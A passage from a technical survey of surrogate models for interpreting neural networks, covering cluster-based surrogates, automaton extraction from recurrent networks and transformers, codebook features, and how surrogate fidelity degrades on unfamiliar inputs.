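where y is a class and the sum runs over the clusters zₖ. Suppose 80% of the training images in one cluster are cats, compared with 10% in another. An image that belongs 70% to the first cluster and 30% to the second gets a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59% for "cat". The full surrogate averages the predictions of all the chosen layers, normally with equal weights.

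Even with equal weights, the last layer influences the label more than the early layers do. Early layers group images mostly by colour and simple shapes, so their clusters mix the classes. Suppose the clusters in three early layers each give an image 10% for "horse" and 25% for "deer", and the last layer's cluster gives 95% for "horse". The average is (3 × 0.10 + 0.95) / 4 = 31% for "horse" and at most 20% for "deer", so the last layer determines the label with only a quarter of the weight.

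### How closely the clusters matched the network

Liu and Arık tested the method on CIFAR-10, with a 56-layer network and four chosen layers, and on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 59% | 51% | 61% |

A retrained copy of each network would probably agree with the original about as often as the original is right, so 92.3% is a good score on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the surrogate agrees with the network barely more often than a retrained copy probably would, even though the surrogate uses the network's own activations.

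The scores also imply that the surrogate repeats between 60% and 80% of the network's mistakes on CIFAR-10. The two models disagree on 7.7% of images and the network is 2.4 points more accurate, so the surrogate can be right where the network is wrong on at most (7.7 − 2.4)/2 ≈ 2.6% of images. Both are therefore right on between 81.8% and 84.5% of images. Since they agree on 92.3%, they make the same mistake on 7.8% to 10.5% of images, and the network is wrong on 13.1%. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives a range of 24% to 62% of the network's mistakes.

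On the CIFAR-10 training images, fidelity and accuracy were both 100%. The network had labelled all of these images correctly, so it had made no mistakes for the surrogate to copy.

### Only the last step is easy to read

Liu and Arık say a surrogate should be no more complex than its target, and they call theirs simple. At least the final step is simple, since with four layers, 15 clusters per layer and ten classes, it consists of 600 class frequencies and some averaging. People can also look at the training images nearest each centroid. One cluster in the last chosen layer shows horses' bodies facing the same way, while one in the first chosen layer groups cats with frogs in similar greyish-green colours.

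Using the surrogate on a new image still requires finding which clusters the image belongs to. For the last chosen layer, this means running nearly all of the target network and then the encoder. The complete surrogate therefore contains most of the target network plus four encoders, and it makes none of these parts easier to understand.

High fidelity is also easier to reach when the clusters are closer to the output. Grouping images by the network's final label would give ten clusters and perfect fidelity but explain nothing. Liu and Arık report only a combined score of 92.3% for all four layers, so it is unclear how high the fidelity would be with the earlier layers alone.

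### Two tests with users

The clusters may still help people find similar examples. Liu and Arık ran a study with 18 users and 316 trials. In each trial, they showed a user a CIFAR-100 test image beside 12 training images, three from each of four sources, and asked which training image was most similar to the test image.

| Source of the training images | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| The ten most similar according to the surrogate | 130 |
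| Random images with the same detailed label as the test image | 117 |
| The ten nearest by the network's final features | 56 |
| Random images from the broad class the network predicted | 13 |

The surrogate's small lead over the detailed labels could be due to chance, but its lead over the network's final features is large. As evidence that the surrogate explains the network, the large lead is only partly in its favour, because the network computes its answer directly from the final features, and by those features other images are more similar than the ones the surrogate chose. The surrogate probably found more convincing pictures because it also uses early layers, whose information about colour and shape may have had little effect on the network's decision.

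In the second study, 16 users saw a photograph of a magnetic tile, a network's verdict on whether it was defective, and three training images as supporting evidence. Over 419 trials, they rated their trust in the verdict from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.67 when the surrogate chose the images and 3.91 when those images also had the predicted label. It was 3.01 for random images with the predicted label and 2.59 for completely random images. However, Liu and Arık averaged over correct and incorrect verdicts, so the surrogate's images may also have raised trust in wrong verdicts, which would be harmful.

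### From hidden states to an automaton

Clusters can replace more of the computation in a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state and updates it after each symbol:

hₜ = f(Uxₜ + Whₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the new symbol in numerical form, U and W are weights, and f is an activation function. The next hidden state depends only on the current one and the new symbol. If we replace the hidden states with clusters, we can therefore look up each update in a table instead of running the network again.

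The result is a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. An automaton that classifies sequences also assigns an answer to each state. The master's thesis *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) describes the usual method, which is to collect hidden states from many strings, cluster them, read off the transitions between clusters, and minimise the automaton.

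Suppose a network with a single hidden number has learned whether a string contains an odd number of ones. An analyst records these values:

| String so far | Hidden state | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | −0.95 | E |
| 0 | −0.91 | E |
| 1 | 0.93 | O |
| 10 | 0.88 | O |
| 11 | −0.90 | E |
| 101 | −0.94 | E |

With k = 2, k-means separates the negative values (E) from the positive ones (O). The empty string is in E. Adding a 0 leaves it in E, and adding a 1 moves it to O. From O, a 0 leads from "1" to "10", which is also in O, and a 1 leads from "1" to "11", which is in E. The whole automaton is

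| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | E | O | even |
| O | O | E | odd |

For the string 1101, the two-state machine starts in E, moves to O, E, E and O, and correctly answers "odd". Two states are enough for strings of any length, whereas a decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs over a million leaves for 20-bit strings.

If the analyst had chosen k = 3, k-means might have divided E into two clusters. Minimisation repairs this by merging states that produce the same outputs for every possible continuation. It never changes the automaton's output, so the analyst can safely start with too many clusters.

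### When one cluster leads to two

Too few clusters cause a worse problem. Suppose the network checks whether the number of ones in a string is a multiple of three. Its hidden states form three groups, one for each remainder, but with k = 2 the remainders 1 and 2 may end up in the same cluster. If the next symbol is a 1, strings with remainder 1 stay in that cluster while strings with remainder 2 leave it, so the same cluster and symbol lead to two different clusters.

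According to Marzouk, a common remedy is to keep whichever transition occurs more often, but in this example that could ruin the surrogate. If staying is slightly more common, the automaton can never leave the cluster once it enters, so it outputs "no" for every string that contains a 1. On long random strings, it agrees with the network about two-thirds of the time, exactly as often as a surrogate that always outputs "no".

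Other methods make the clusters finer. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) fits a small classifier to separate the conflicting hidden states, then splits the cluster along the classifier's boundary. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) puts hidden states in the same cluster if a chain of short steps connects them. When a conflict appears, it halves the maximum step length and starts again. The finished automaton reproduces all the recorded sequences but does not define transitions that never occurred in them.

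### Keeping the probabilities

An extraction method can also keep both transitions and record how often each occurs. In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) cluster the hidden states with k-means and turn each training example into the sequence of clusters it passes through. They arrange these sequences in a tree and merge nodes that end in the same cluster and have similar continuations. The merged tree becomes an automaton with a probability on each transition. They start with two clusters and add one at a time until fidelity reaches the level the user requested.

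They compared this with a clustering baseline that keeps only the most frequent transitions. The targets were gated recurrent networks, which have extra machinery for retaining information, with 512 hidden units. Average fidelity was as follows:

| Task | Probabilistic automaton | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars (seven simple rules for strings) | 94% | 64% |
| Balanced brackets | 85% | 55% |
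| Short film reviews | 89% | 64% |
| Longer film reviews | 96% | 62% |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the probabilistic automaton takes clusters as input, not symbols or words. The network therefore has to process each new review before the automaton can classify it. The resulting sequence includes the cluster that contains the final hidden state, and the network computes its label from that state in one step. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they meant the automaton to help interpret the network, not to make predictions by itself.

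The networks for two of the Tomita grammars had probably also learned very little. One grammar accepts only strings with an even number of each symbol. About a quarter of the random test strings satisfy this, so always answering "no" would be right about 75% of the time, and the networks scored 74.5% and 75.4%. On the other grammar, always answering "no" would score about 67%, and the networks scored 64.0% and 66.4%. If these networks did answer "no" nearly every time, they would be very easy to copy.

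With ten clusters, the automata averaged 16 states for the Tomita grammars, but the one for longer reviews had 1,505. Nobody can read an automaton that large as a whole, but software can still use it. Dong and colleagues used theirs to detect reviews that had been slightly altered to fool the network, since the automaton's output for such reviews tends not to favor one label clearly. Having to run the network first is not a drawback for this use.

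### State merging on the Tomita grammars

Merrill and Tsilivis (*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, 2022) obtained much better results with automata that take only the string as input. They trained simple recurrent networks with 100 hidden units until every network was 100% accurate, so an automaton's accuracy also measured its fidelity to the network.

Merrill and Tsilivis start with a tree that contains every prefix of 300 short strings. They merge two prefixes if the network produces the same output for both and their hidden states point in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.99). Merging creates loops, which allow the automaton to process strings longer than any in the tree. A final minimisation removes the remaining duplicates. For comparison, they also clustered the hidden states with k-means, using 20 clusters and majority votes to resolve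 conflicting transitions. They tested both methods on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols.

| Strings the grammar allows | States needed | State merging | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only a's | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Repetitions of ab | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3. No odd run of a's followed by an odd run of b's | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 4. No aaa | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 5. Even numbers of a's and of b's | 4 | 100% | 100% |
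| 6. Numbers of a's and b's that differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 7. b's, then a's, then b's, then a's | 4 | 99.6% | 57.4% |

The k-means automata average 94% over the seven grammars, the same as Dong and colleagues' probabilistic automata, without running the network. Clustering can therefore do much better than the 64% of Dong and colleagues' clustering baseline. Their networks were gated, the ones for two of the grammars had probably failed to learn the rule, and the baseline had at most ten clusters. But k-means failed badly on the seventh grammar, where its smallest automaton had collapsed to a single state.

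Merrill and Tsilivis also found that longer training makes extraction easier, and can do so even after accuracy stops improving. On the sixth grammar, a network was already perfectly accurate after two passes through its training data, but after 20 passes state merging needed far fewer strings to find the correct automaton. The number of states before minimisation also tended to fall during training, which suggests that hidden states with the same role were moving closer together.

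### Automata for real words

Ginn and colleagues applied the method to real language data, extracting transducers (automata that output symbols as they run) from simple recurrent networks. One task was inflecting words, such as turning "run" into "runs" for the third person singular. On nine of 22 languages, the extracted transducer's accuracy was within five percentage points of that of a handwritten one, which took about 40 hours per language to write. For Cebuano, both were 86.5% accurate, but the extracted transducer had 280 states, compared with 30 in the handwritten one.

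The transducers did much worse at predicting pronunciation from spelling, with accuracies between 6% and 60%. The network processes letters from left to right, so when it reaches the "c" in "cent", its hidden state has no information about the "e" that makes the "c" soft, and better clustering cannot add that information.

Ginn and colleagues wanted accurate transducers rather than explanations. They measured agreement with the true outputs and added a training penalty that encourages the network to behave like an automaton. Their results support replacing a network with clusters when it has been trained this way, but are weaker evidence for networks trained without the penalty.

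### No general test of equivalence

An extracted automaton that matches the network on every test string may still differ from it on a longer one. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, study ReLU recurrent networks used as language models, which give each string a weight. They prove that no algorithm can determine, for every such network, whether a probabilistic automaton gives every string the same weight as the network.

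The proof relies on an older result that such networks can imitate any computer program if their numbers have unlimited precision. A single hidden unit can store a whole string of bits as a fraction. The string 101, for instance, becomes

1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64 = 0.265625

and the string can grow without limit. A general equivalence test would then answer questions about programs that no algorithm can answer, such as whether a given program ever stops.

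Checking only strings up to a maximum length makes the question answerable, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially. If the network's weights form a probability distribution, approximating the largest difference from the automaton over those strings is NP-hard.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states and are finite automata in principle. This is little help in practice because the number of states is so large. A network with 100 hidden units would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, even if each unit could only be −1 or 1.

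These limits matter for L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 and that many extraction methods use. L* learns an automaton through two kinds of query. The first checks whether a particular string belongs to the language, which is easy to do by running the network on the string. The second checks whether the current proposed automaton is correct and, if it is not, must return a counterexample. For this second query, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav suggested in 2018 comparing the proposed automaton with another one, built by partitioning the network's hidden states. When the two automata disagree on a string, the network's classification of that string shows whether to correct the proposed automaton or refine the partition.

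In Dong and colleagues' experiments, this version of L* was about three points more faithful than the probabilistic automata on the artificial languages. It ran out of time on the film reviews, where the alphabet is a vocabulary of more than 20,000 words.

### Automata from transformers

At each position, a transformer combines information from all the earlier symbols instead of passing a hidden state from one symbol to the next, so an automaton's transitions don't correspond to a step in the network. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore calls its automaton's transitions more of a "simulation" than an accurate description of how a transformer works.

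An automaton can still match a transformer's outputs. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) applied the L* approach to one-layer transformers, using the activations just before the output as states. They trained the transformers on strings of 32 symbols from seven simple languages. In 19 of 21 runs, the method recovered the exact automaton the transformer was supposed to learn.

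An extracted automaton can be correct for the task and still fail to match the transformer. On parity, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. The method returned the correct parity automaton in two of three runs, but near the end of 100-symbol strings the extracted automata agreed with the transformers only 49.6% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

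In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid strings. For the language of strings containing only ones, the transformers got none of the last ten positions right on 100-symbol test strings. The extracted automata matched the transformers perfectly and lacked the state for invalid strings, which showed that the transformers had learned a different language from the intended one.

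A transformer's hidden states seem more likely to form usable clusters when it has learned the task well. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), transformers learned two languages perfectly, and a classifier could separate the states of the correct automaton for both. The states overlapped for a third language, on which the best accuracy was 98.3%.

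Clusters can also look meaningful when the network is untrained. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states and six visible symbols, clustered their activations into four groups, and compared the transitions between groups with the true transitions between hidden states. The table gives the KL divergence from the true transition probabilities, where lower is better.

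| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

With clear symbols, the clusters do much better than the shuffled control, but clusters from a transformer with random weights do almost as well. Training helps only in the middle case. An automaton extracted from a trained network should therefore have to outperform one extracted from an untrained copy.

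X also tested whether the clusters matter to the transformer's output, by replacing the activations at one position with those from another sequence. When the symbols clearly revealed the state, activations from a different cluster changed the output distribution by 0.227 more in KL divergence than activations from the same cluster. The difference fell to 0.072 in the middle case and 0.002 when the symbols barely revealed the state. An untrained copy cannot explain these effects, because the test measures how the trained transformer uses its activations.

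Large language models have such large vocabularies that, according to *ReGA* (2025), it is infeasible to build an automaton with a separate transition for each word or word fragment. *ReGA* instead clusters the model's states with k-means and records only how often one cluster follows another.

### Discrete codes in language models

A language model's state contains far too much information for one cluster to hold, so *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) describes each state with several clusters. The method gives a layer a codebook, usually of 10,000 vectors called codes, and replaces the layer's activations with the sum of the k codes most similar to them. With k = 8, the choice of codes carries at most 91 bits, compared with 16,384 bits for 1,024 activations stored at 16 bits each.

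The largest model, which had 410 million parameters and 24 layers, predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) in Wikipedia articles.

| Version | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codes | 50.5% |
| With 64 codes per attention head | 48.4% |
| With 8 codes per attention head | 46.7% |
| 160 million parameters, no codes | 46.8% |

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions. With eight codes per head, the model loses about as much accuracy as it would from shrinking to less than half its size. That loss is modest for such a tight restriction. However, Tamkin and colleagues retrained the whole model along with the codes, which produced a new network, and its accuracy does not measure how often it agrees with the original.

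They also kept the model fixed and trained only the codes, as a surrogate for an existing network requires. Accuracy fell to 31.2%. By the accuracy bound, this version agrees with the original on at most about 81% of tokens, and possibly far fewer.

In a smaller test, Tamkin and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from a machine with 100 known states. Some codes switched on almost only for one state, with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single units. Swapping in the codes for another state shifted the predictions towards what should follow that state. These results came from the model with the clearest codes, which used one code per layer component. It was a poor copy of the transformer without codes, making valid moves only 63.7% of the time, against 96.8%.

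The language model is also far from simple. It has 384 codebooks, one for each of the 16 attention heads in its 24 layers, and 3.84 million codes in total, although many may never be used. With eight codes per head, each token activates 3,072 of them. People can look up the texts that activate a particular code, and Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months of the year and for negative emotions. But nobody could follow a whole prediction this way. Adding codes to a model of this size also cut its speed by about half, even with a fast search for the nearest codes.

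More recent methods leave the language model unchanged. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) and *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) train an encoder that assigns each hidden state to its nearest code, and the second also trains a decoder to reconstruct the state from the code. The codes label what the states represent, but the model still computes with the original states. To turn the codes into a surrogate, one would have to feed the reconstructed states back into the model and compare its predictions with the original ones. When Tamkin and colleagues trained their codes only to reconstruct the states of the fixed Wikipedia model, next-token accuracy fell to 28.4%.

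## How surrogates behave on unfamiliar inputs

A fidelity score is an average over the query distribution, the inputs on which the analysts ran the network and the surrogate. It guarantees very little about other inputs.

Suppose a bank's network approves everyone with savings above 10,000 and ignores all other features. In the bank's records, the people with savings above 10,000 are exactly the people with incomes above 30,000. One surrogate tree tests savings and another tests income. Both agree with the network on every recorded applicant, so no test on those records can tell them apart. Then the bank opens a branch in a retirement town, where many customers have large savings and small pensions. The network and the savings tree approve these customers, and the income tree refuses them all. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) uses the same construction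 with two abstract features. If the two features become unrelated, and each is above its threshold half the time, agreement between the network and the tree that tests the wrong feature falls from 100% to 50%.

A high test score limits how poorly a surrogate can mimic the network on new inputs, but only if similar inputs were common in the test. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network on 98% of the applicants in a test, and 5% of those applicants are pensioners. In the worst case, all the disagreements involve pensioners, so the two models disagree on 2/5 = 40% of them. For a group that makes up 2% of the test or less, agreement could be zero. For inputs that never occurred in the test, the score sets no limit. In practice, the R² of Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for house prices fell to 0.289 in the poorest districts.

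### Fitted in one place, tested in another

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested how surrogates behave on unfamiliar inputs using three datasets, each drawn from two places. The target networks had five layers and predicted whether defendants on bail would commit new crimes, whether pupils would graduate on time, and whether patients had diabetes. The researchers fitted the surrogates to data from one state, school district or county and tested them on data from the other.

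The comparison included LIME and SHAP, another method that fits local linear models. To make a global surrogate, Lakkaraju and colleagues kept a few of these local models and used the nearest one for each new input. MUSE fits if-then rules to the training data. Their own method, ROPE, looks for small changes δ to an input that make the surrogate g and the network h disagree, and fits the surrogate to do well even then. It minimises the average over the training inputs of

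max over δ of loss(g(x + δ), h(x + δ))

The table shows agreement with the network in the first place and then in the second.

| Surrogate | Bail | Graduation | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| SHAP | 76% → 66% | 67% → 59% | 83% → 68% |
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 61% → 59% | 57% → 57% | 70% → 68% |
| ROPE, one rule set per cluster | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

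MUSE lost the most, 15 to 18 points. Lakkaraju and colleagues think this is because MUSE relies entirely on the training data, whereas LIME and SHAP also query the network on altered inputs. But the first figure in each pair comes from the data the surrogates were fitted to, so some of the drop is probably ordinary overfitting. Testing on new cases from the first location would have separated overfitting from the effect of changing location.

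ROPE with one rule set per cluster had the highest fidelity in both places. A small drop in fidelity doesn't by itself make a surrogate faithful. The single logistic regression lost nothing on the graduation data, but its agreement started at only 57%, and with two labels a constant surrogate can always reach at least 50%. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a measure that compares agreement before and after perturbing the inputs. A surrogate that is equally poor both times would get a perfect score, so the measure is useful only alongside the agreement itself.

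### Independent features or realistic inputs

Analysts who generate their own inputs choose the query distribution. They can draw each feature separately, much as TREPAN does, or try to preserve the links between features, as Bastani and colleagues did with clusters.

Drawing each feature separately can produce a surrogate that mainly describes how the network treats impossible inputs. Suppose a bank's network receives three documents for each applicant, a payslip, a tax return and a bank statement, and each shows either a high or a low income. In real applications the three always match, and the network approves when they show a high income. Its training data included no conflicting documents, and when documents do conflict, it happens to approve homeowners and refuse everyone else.

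If an analyst draws all four features independently, with even odds, the documents match in only a quarter of the samples. A tree with one test then has two main options:

| Test | Agreement on independent samples | Agreement on real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 87.5% | 50% |
| High income on payslip | 62.5% | 100% |

The last column assumes that half of real applicants own homes, whatever their income. The analyst would choose the homeowner tree, which is useless for real applicants. Marton and colleagues found this problem in their credit card data, where a tree fitted to random inputs did badly on actual clients.

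*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that, in general, a network's outputs on such inputs are extrapolation, because training never constrained them. It recommends generating realistic inputs with a generative model, which learns to imitate the data, but notes that someone then has to check that model too. Realistic sampling can also hide a surrogate's errors. In the savings example, if savings and income always go together in the samples, the samples can't show which one the network uses. Sampling the two independently would immediately show that the income tree doesn't match the network.

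Realistic inputs are better for describing how the network treats people like those in the data, while independent ones are better for finding out which features it responds to. When a surrogate has to serve both purposes, it makes sense to report its fidelity on each kind of sample separately. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) reviews several methods that choose samples more carefully for local surrogates, and concludes that they reduce the instability of explanations without eliminating it.

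### A transformer that matches brackets

The most detailed study of this problem inside a network is by Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 bracket types. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open and match its type. The nesting depth, which is the number of brackets open at that point, never exceeded 10 in the 200,000 training strings.

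The transformers had two layers with one attention head each. An attention head computes a query and a key for every position in the string, each a list of 32 numbers here. It compares the query at the current position with the keys of the positions so far, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. Positions with larger weights contribute more to the head's output. The first head appeared to compute the nesting depth, and the second used that depth to find the bracket that needed closing.

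Friedman and colleagues simplified only the second head of the network. In one version, they ran k-means on keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and replaced each key and query with the nearest cluster centre. In another, they used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions that account for most of the variation and kept only the first few. They compared each simplified network with the original on four test sets of 20,000 strings.

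| Test set | Strings | Original network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar structure | The same order of opening and closing brackets as a training string, with different bracket types | 100% |
| New structure, short | An order absent from training, up to 32 symbols | nearly 100% |
| New structure, long | An order absent from training, more than 32 symbols | nearly 100% |
| New depth | Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% |

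For example, if ()[] is in the training data, {}() has a familiar structure and {()} has a different one. Accuracy here covers only closing brackets at least ten positions from their opening brackets, since closer ones are easier.

Agreement between the original and simplified networks was measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their attention weights and by how often they predicted the same closing bracket.

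With only four of the 32 dimensions kept, the simplified network matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar structures. Its predictions differed considerably from the original's on new structures, which the original handled almost perfectly. Agreement was also lower on new depths, and k-means produced the same pattern. Testing only on familiar structures would have wrongly suggested that four numbers per key or query capture all that matters in the head.

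A bracket and its partner are always an odd number of positions apart, so whether a depth is odd or even helps greatly in finding the match, and the keys and queries encode it strongly. The simplified networks kept this coarse information but lost some of the exact depth. On short new structures, they tended to attend to positions too early in the string, an even number of steps from the right one. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network failed on some strings at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded.

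The familiar test set was unusually easy, though. Its longest string had 30 symbols, far shorter than many training strings, because long structures almost never repeat. Ten brackets can form 42 balanced structures, and 30 brackets can form about 9.7 million. When Friedman and colleagues drew a fresh sample from the training distribution, almost every string had a new structure, and the results were nearly identical to those for long new structures. The low agreement on long new structures is therefore better described as a failure on typical inputs, hidden by an easy test set, than as a failure on unfamiliar ones. The set with deeper nesting is the clear out-of-distribution test.

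### A simplification that does better than the network

Friedman and colleagues also tried one-hot attention, a simplification that uses no data and gives all the weight to the position with the highest score. It matched the original model closely on familiar and new structures, but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original.

For example, suppose the original gives a weight of 0.4 to the correct bracket, a round one, and 0.2 to each of three square brackets. The square brackets add up to 0.6, so the original may predict a square closing bracket. A surrogate with one-hot attention uses only the bracket with the highest weight, so it correctly predicts a round one. The improvement was indeed largest at high depths and in cases where the original already gave the correct position the most weight.

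The SVD and k-means surrogates did worse on new inputs than the network, while the surrogate with one-hot attention did better. A surrogate that does better than the network is more dangerous for anyone deciding whether to deploy the network, because it passes tests that the network would fail.

### The same test on computer code

The bracket task is artificial, so Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with transformers that predict the next character in computer programs. The transformers had four layers with four heads each and were trained on Java functions with nesting up to three levels deep. Friedman and colleagues tested them on other Java functions, Java functions with deeper nesting, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified each head separately with SVD and measured agreement on characters that the original model predicted correctly.

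Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the unfamiliar languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next. The gap was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, which depend mostly on nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and names that had already appeared in the function.

One attention head stood out on repeated names. Reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on unfamiliar languages. The head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps copy what came next. A test on familiar data would have given some warning here, since agreement fell by 25 points even on Java.

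In a third task, transformers translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. A small gap appeared when the sequences were longer than in training, but not when the instructions used a known verb, "jump", in new combinations.

### Missing data or weak features

Friedman and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the gaps. The first is that the data used to fit the simplifications did not include the new kinds of input. For instance, K-means centres fitted to depths of at most 10 have no cluster for depth 13. If that is the whole problem, adding such inputs to the fitting data should solve it.

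The network may also represent some features weakly, even though its output depends on them. SVD keeps the directions with the most variation, regardless of how the network uses them. If one feature has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 1, keeping only the first preserves 99% of the variation but loses the second feature completely. The surrogate can still predict the network's output when the first feature determines it, but otherwise it can only guess. More data would help only if it made the weak feature vary more.

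Weak features and missing data probably both contribute. The long new structures resemble the strings used to fit the simplifications, so missing data can't explain the low agreement there, which is good evidence for weak features. Missing data more naturally explains the result for the deeper brackets. The result for "jump" also fits the missing-data explanation, since earlier research found that networks that generalise well represent "jump" much like the other verbs, so a simplification fitted to those verbs should still apply.

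Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, 2026) found that image networks tended to do worse on new classes when their representations of familiar classes used fewer effective dimensions. They did not study surrogates, but the result is another reason to be careful about discarding dimensions that look unnecessary on familiar data.

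Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and that they simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole chain of components might cause larger gaps, because errors in one could feed into the next.

### Evidence from larger language models

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) extend the result to larger models in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They studied circuits, which keep a small share of a network's connections and disable the rest, in three language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using several versions of each task. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. On a scale where 1 means that the circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour, a circuit that kept 5% of the connections scored 0.93 when the question was about the first object in the list and 0.27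 when it was about the eighth.

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task versions. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. Overall, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded between versions that most people would consider the same task.

They address this by grouping prompts for which similar connections matter and then finding one circuit per group, much as a surrogate with regimes fits one model per cluster. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where the model works differently. This helps with variety within the data, but a prompt unlike any of the groups is still a problem. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, now includes a check of whether a circuit found on one task carries over to a related one.

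Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, tested a way to repair a simplification for new data. They worked with tools that approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. In their account, these tools fail because a network's activations lie mostly along a limited set of directions, and new kinds of text rotate that set away from the directions the dictionary covers. If all the activity lay along one direction and the dictionary covered a direction at an angle θ to it, the share of squared length lost would be sin²θ, which is 3% at 10 degrees, 25% at 30 degrees and 50% at 45 degrees.

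The repair needs no labels and about 2,048 activation vectors from the new text. It rotates the dictionary towards the new directions, then refits the dictionary's entries. The table shows how much the model's next-token loss changes when the dictionary's approximation replaces one layer's output, so lower is better.

| Model and new text | Old dictionary | Retrained from scratch | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
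| GPT-2 Small, recent web pages | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| GPT-2 Small, financial filings | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| GPT-2 Small, prompts that induce false answers | 0.047 | 0.276 | 0.001 |
| Pythia-1.4B, recent web pages | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.027 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Pythia-1.4B, prompts that induce false answers | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.028 |

The repair removed 41% to 97% of the error on GPT-2 Small, but only 3% to 23% on Pythia, a model about ten times as large. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, with a slightly different kind of dictionary, it removed 8%. The remaining error may have little to do with unfamiliar text, since dictionaries are also imperfect on familiar text. Retraining from scratch on 100 million tokens of new text made the results worse in three of the six cases, so fitting a simplification to the right data does not guarantee that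 it will be good.

Rotation alone was not enough either. On the prompts that induce false answers, Lim and colleagues measured how much GPT-2's output depended on the dictionary entries the method ranked most important. The score fell from 0.74 with the old dictionary to 0.44 after rotation, although the rotated dictionary covered exactly the right directions. Refitting the entries as well raised the score to 0.96.

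All these repairs require someone to notice that the inputs have changed. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, found that unfamiliar prompts, even ones with subtle typos, activate more spurious concepts inside language models, and use this to measure how unfamiliar a prompt is. A similar measure could warn analysts when to stop relying on a surrogate. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal workings, conclude that current methods still struggle when the data change.

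### Predicting unfamiliar behaviour from familiar data

Researchers can sometimes predict what a network will do on new inputs without running it on them. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the first, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the second, the brackets must also nest properly. The rules differ on strings such as `)(`, which never appeared in training.

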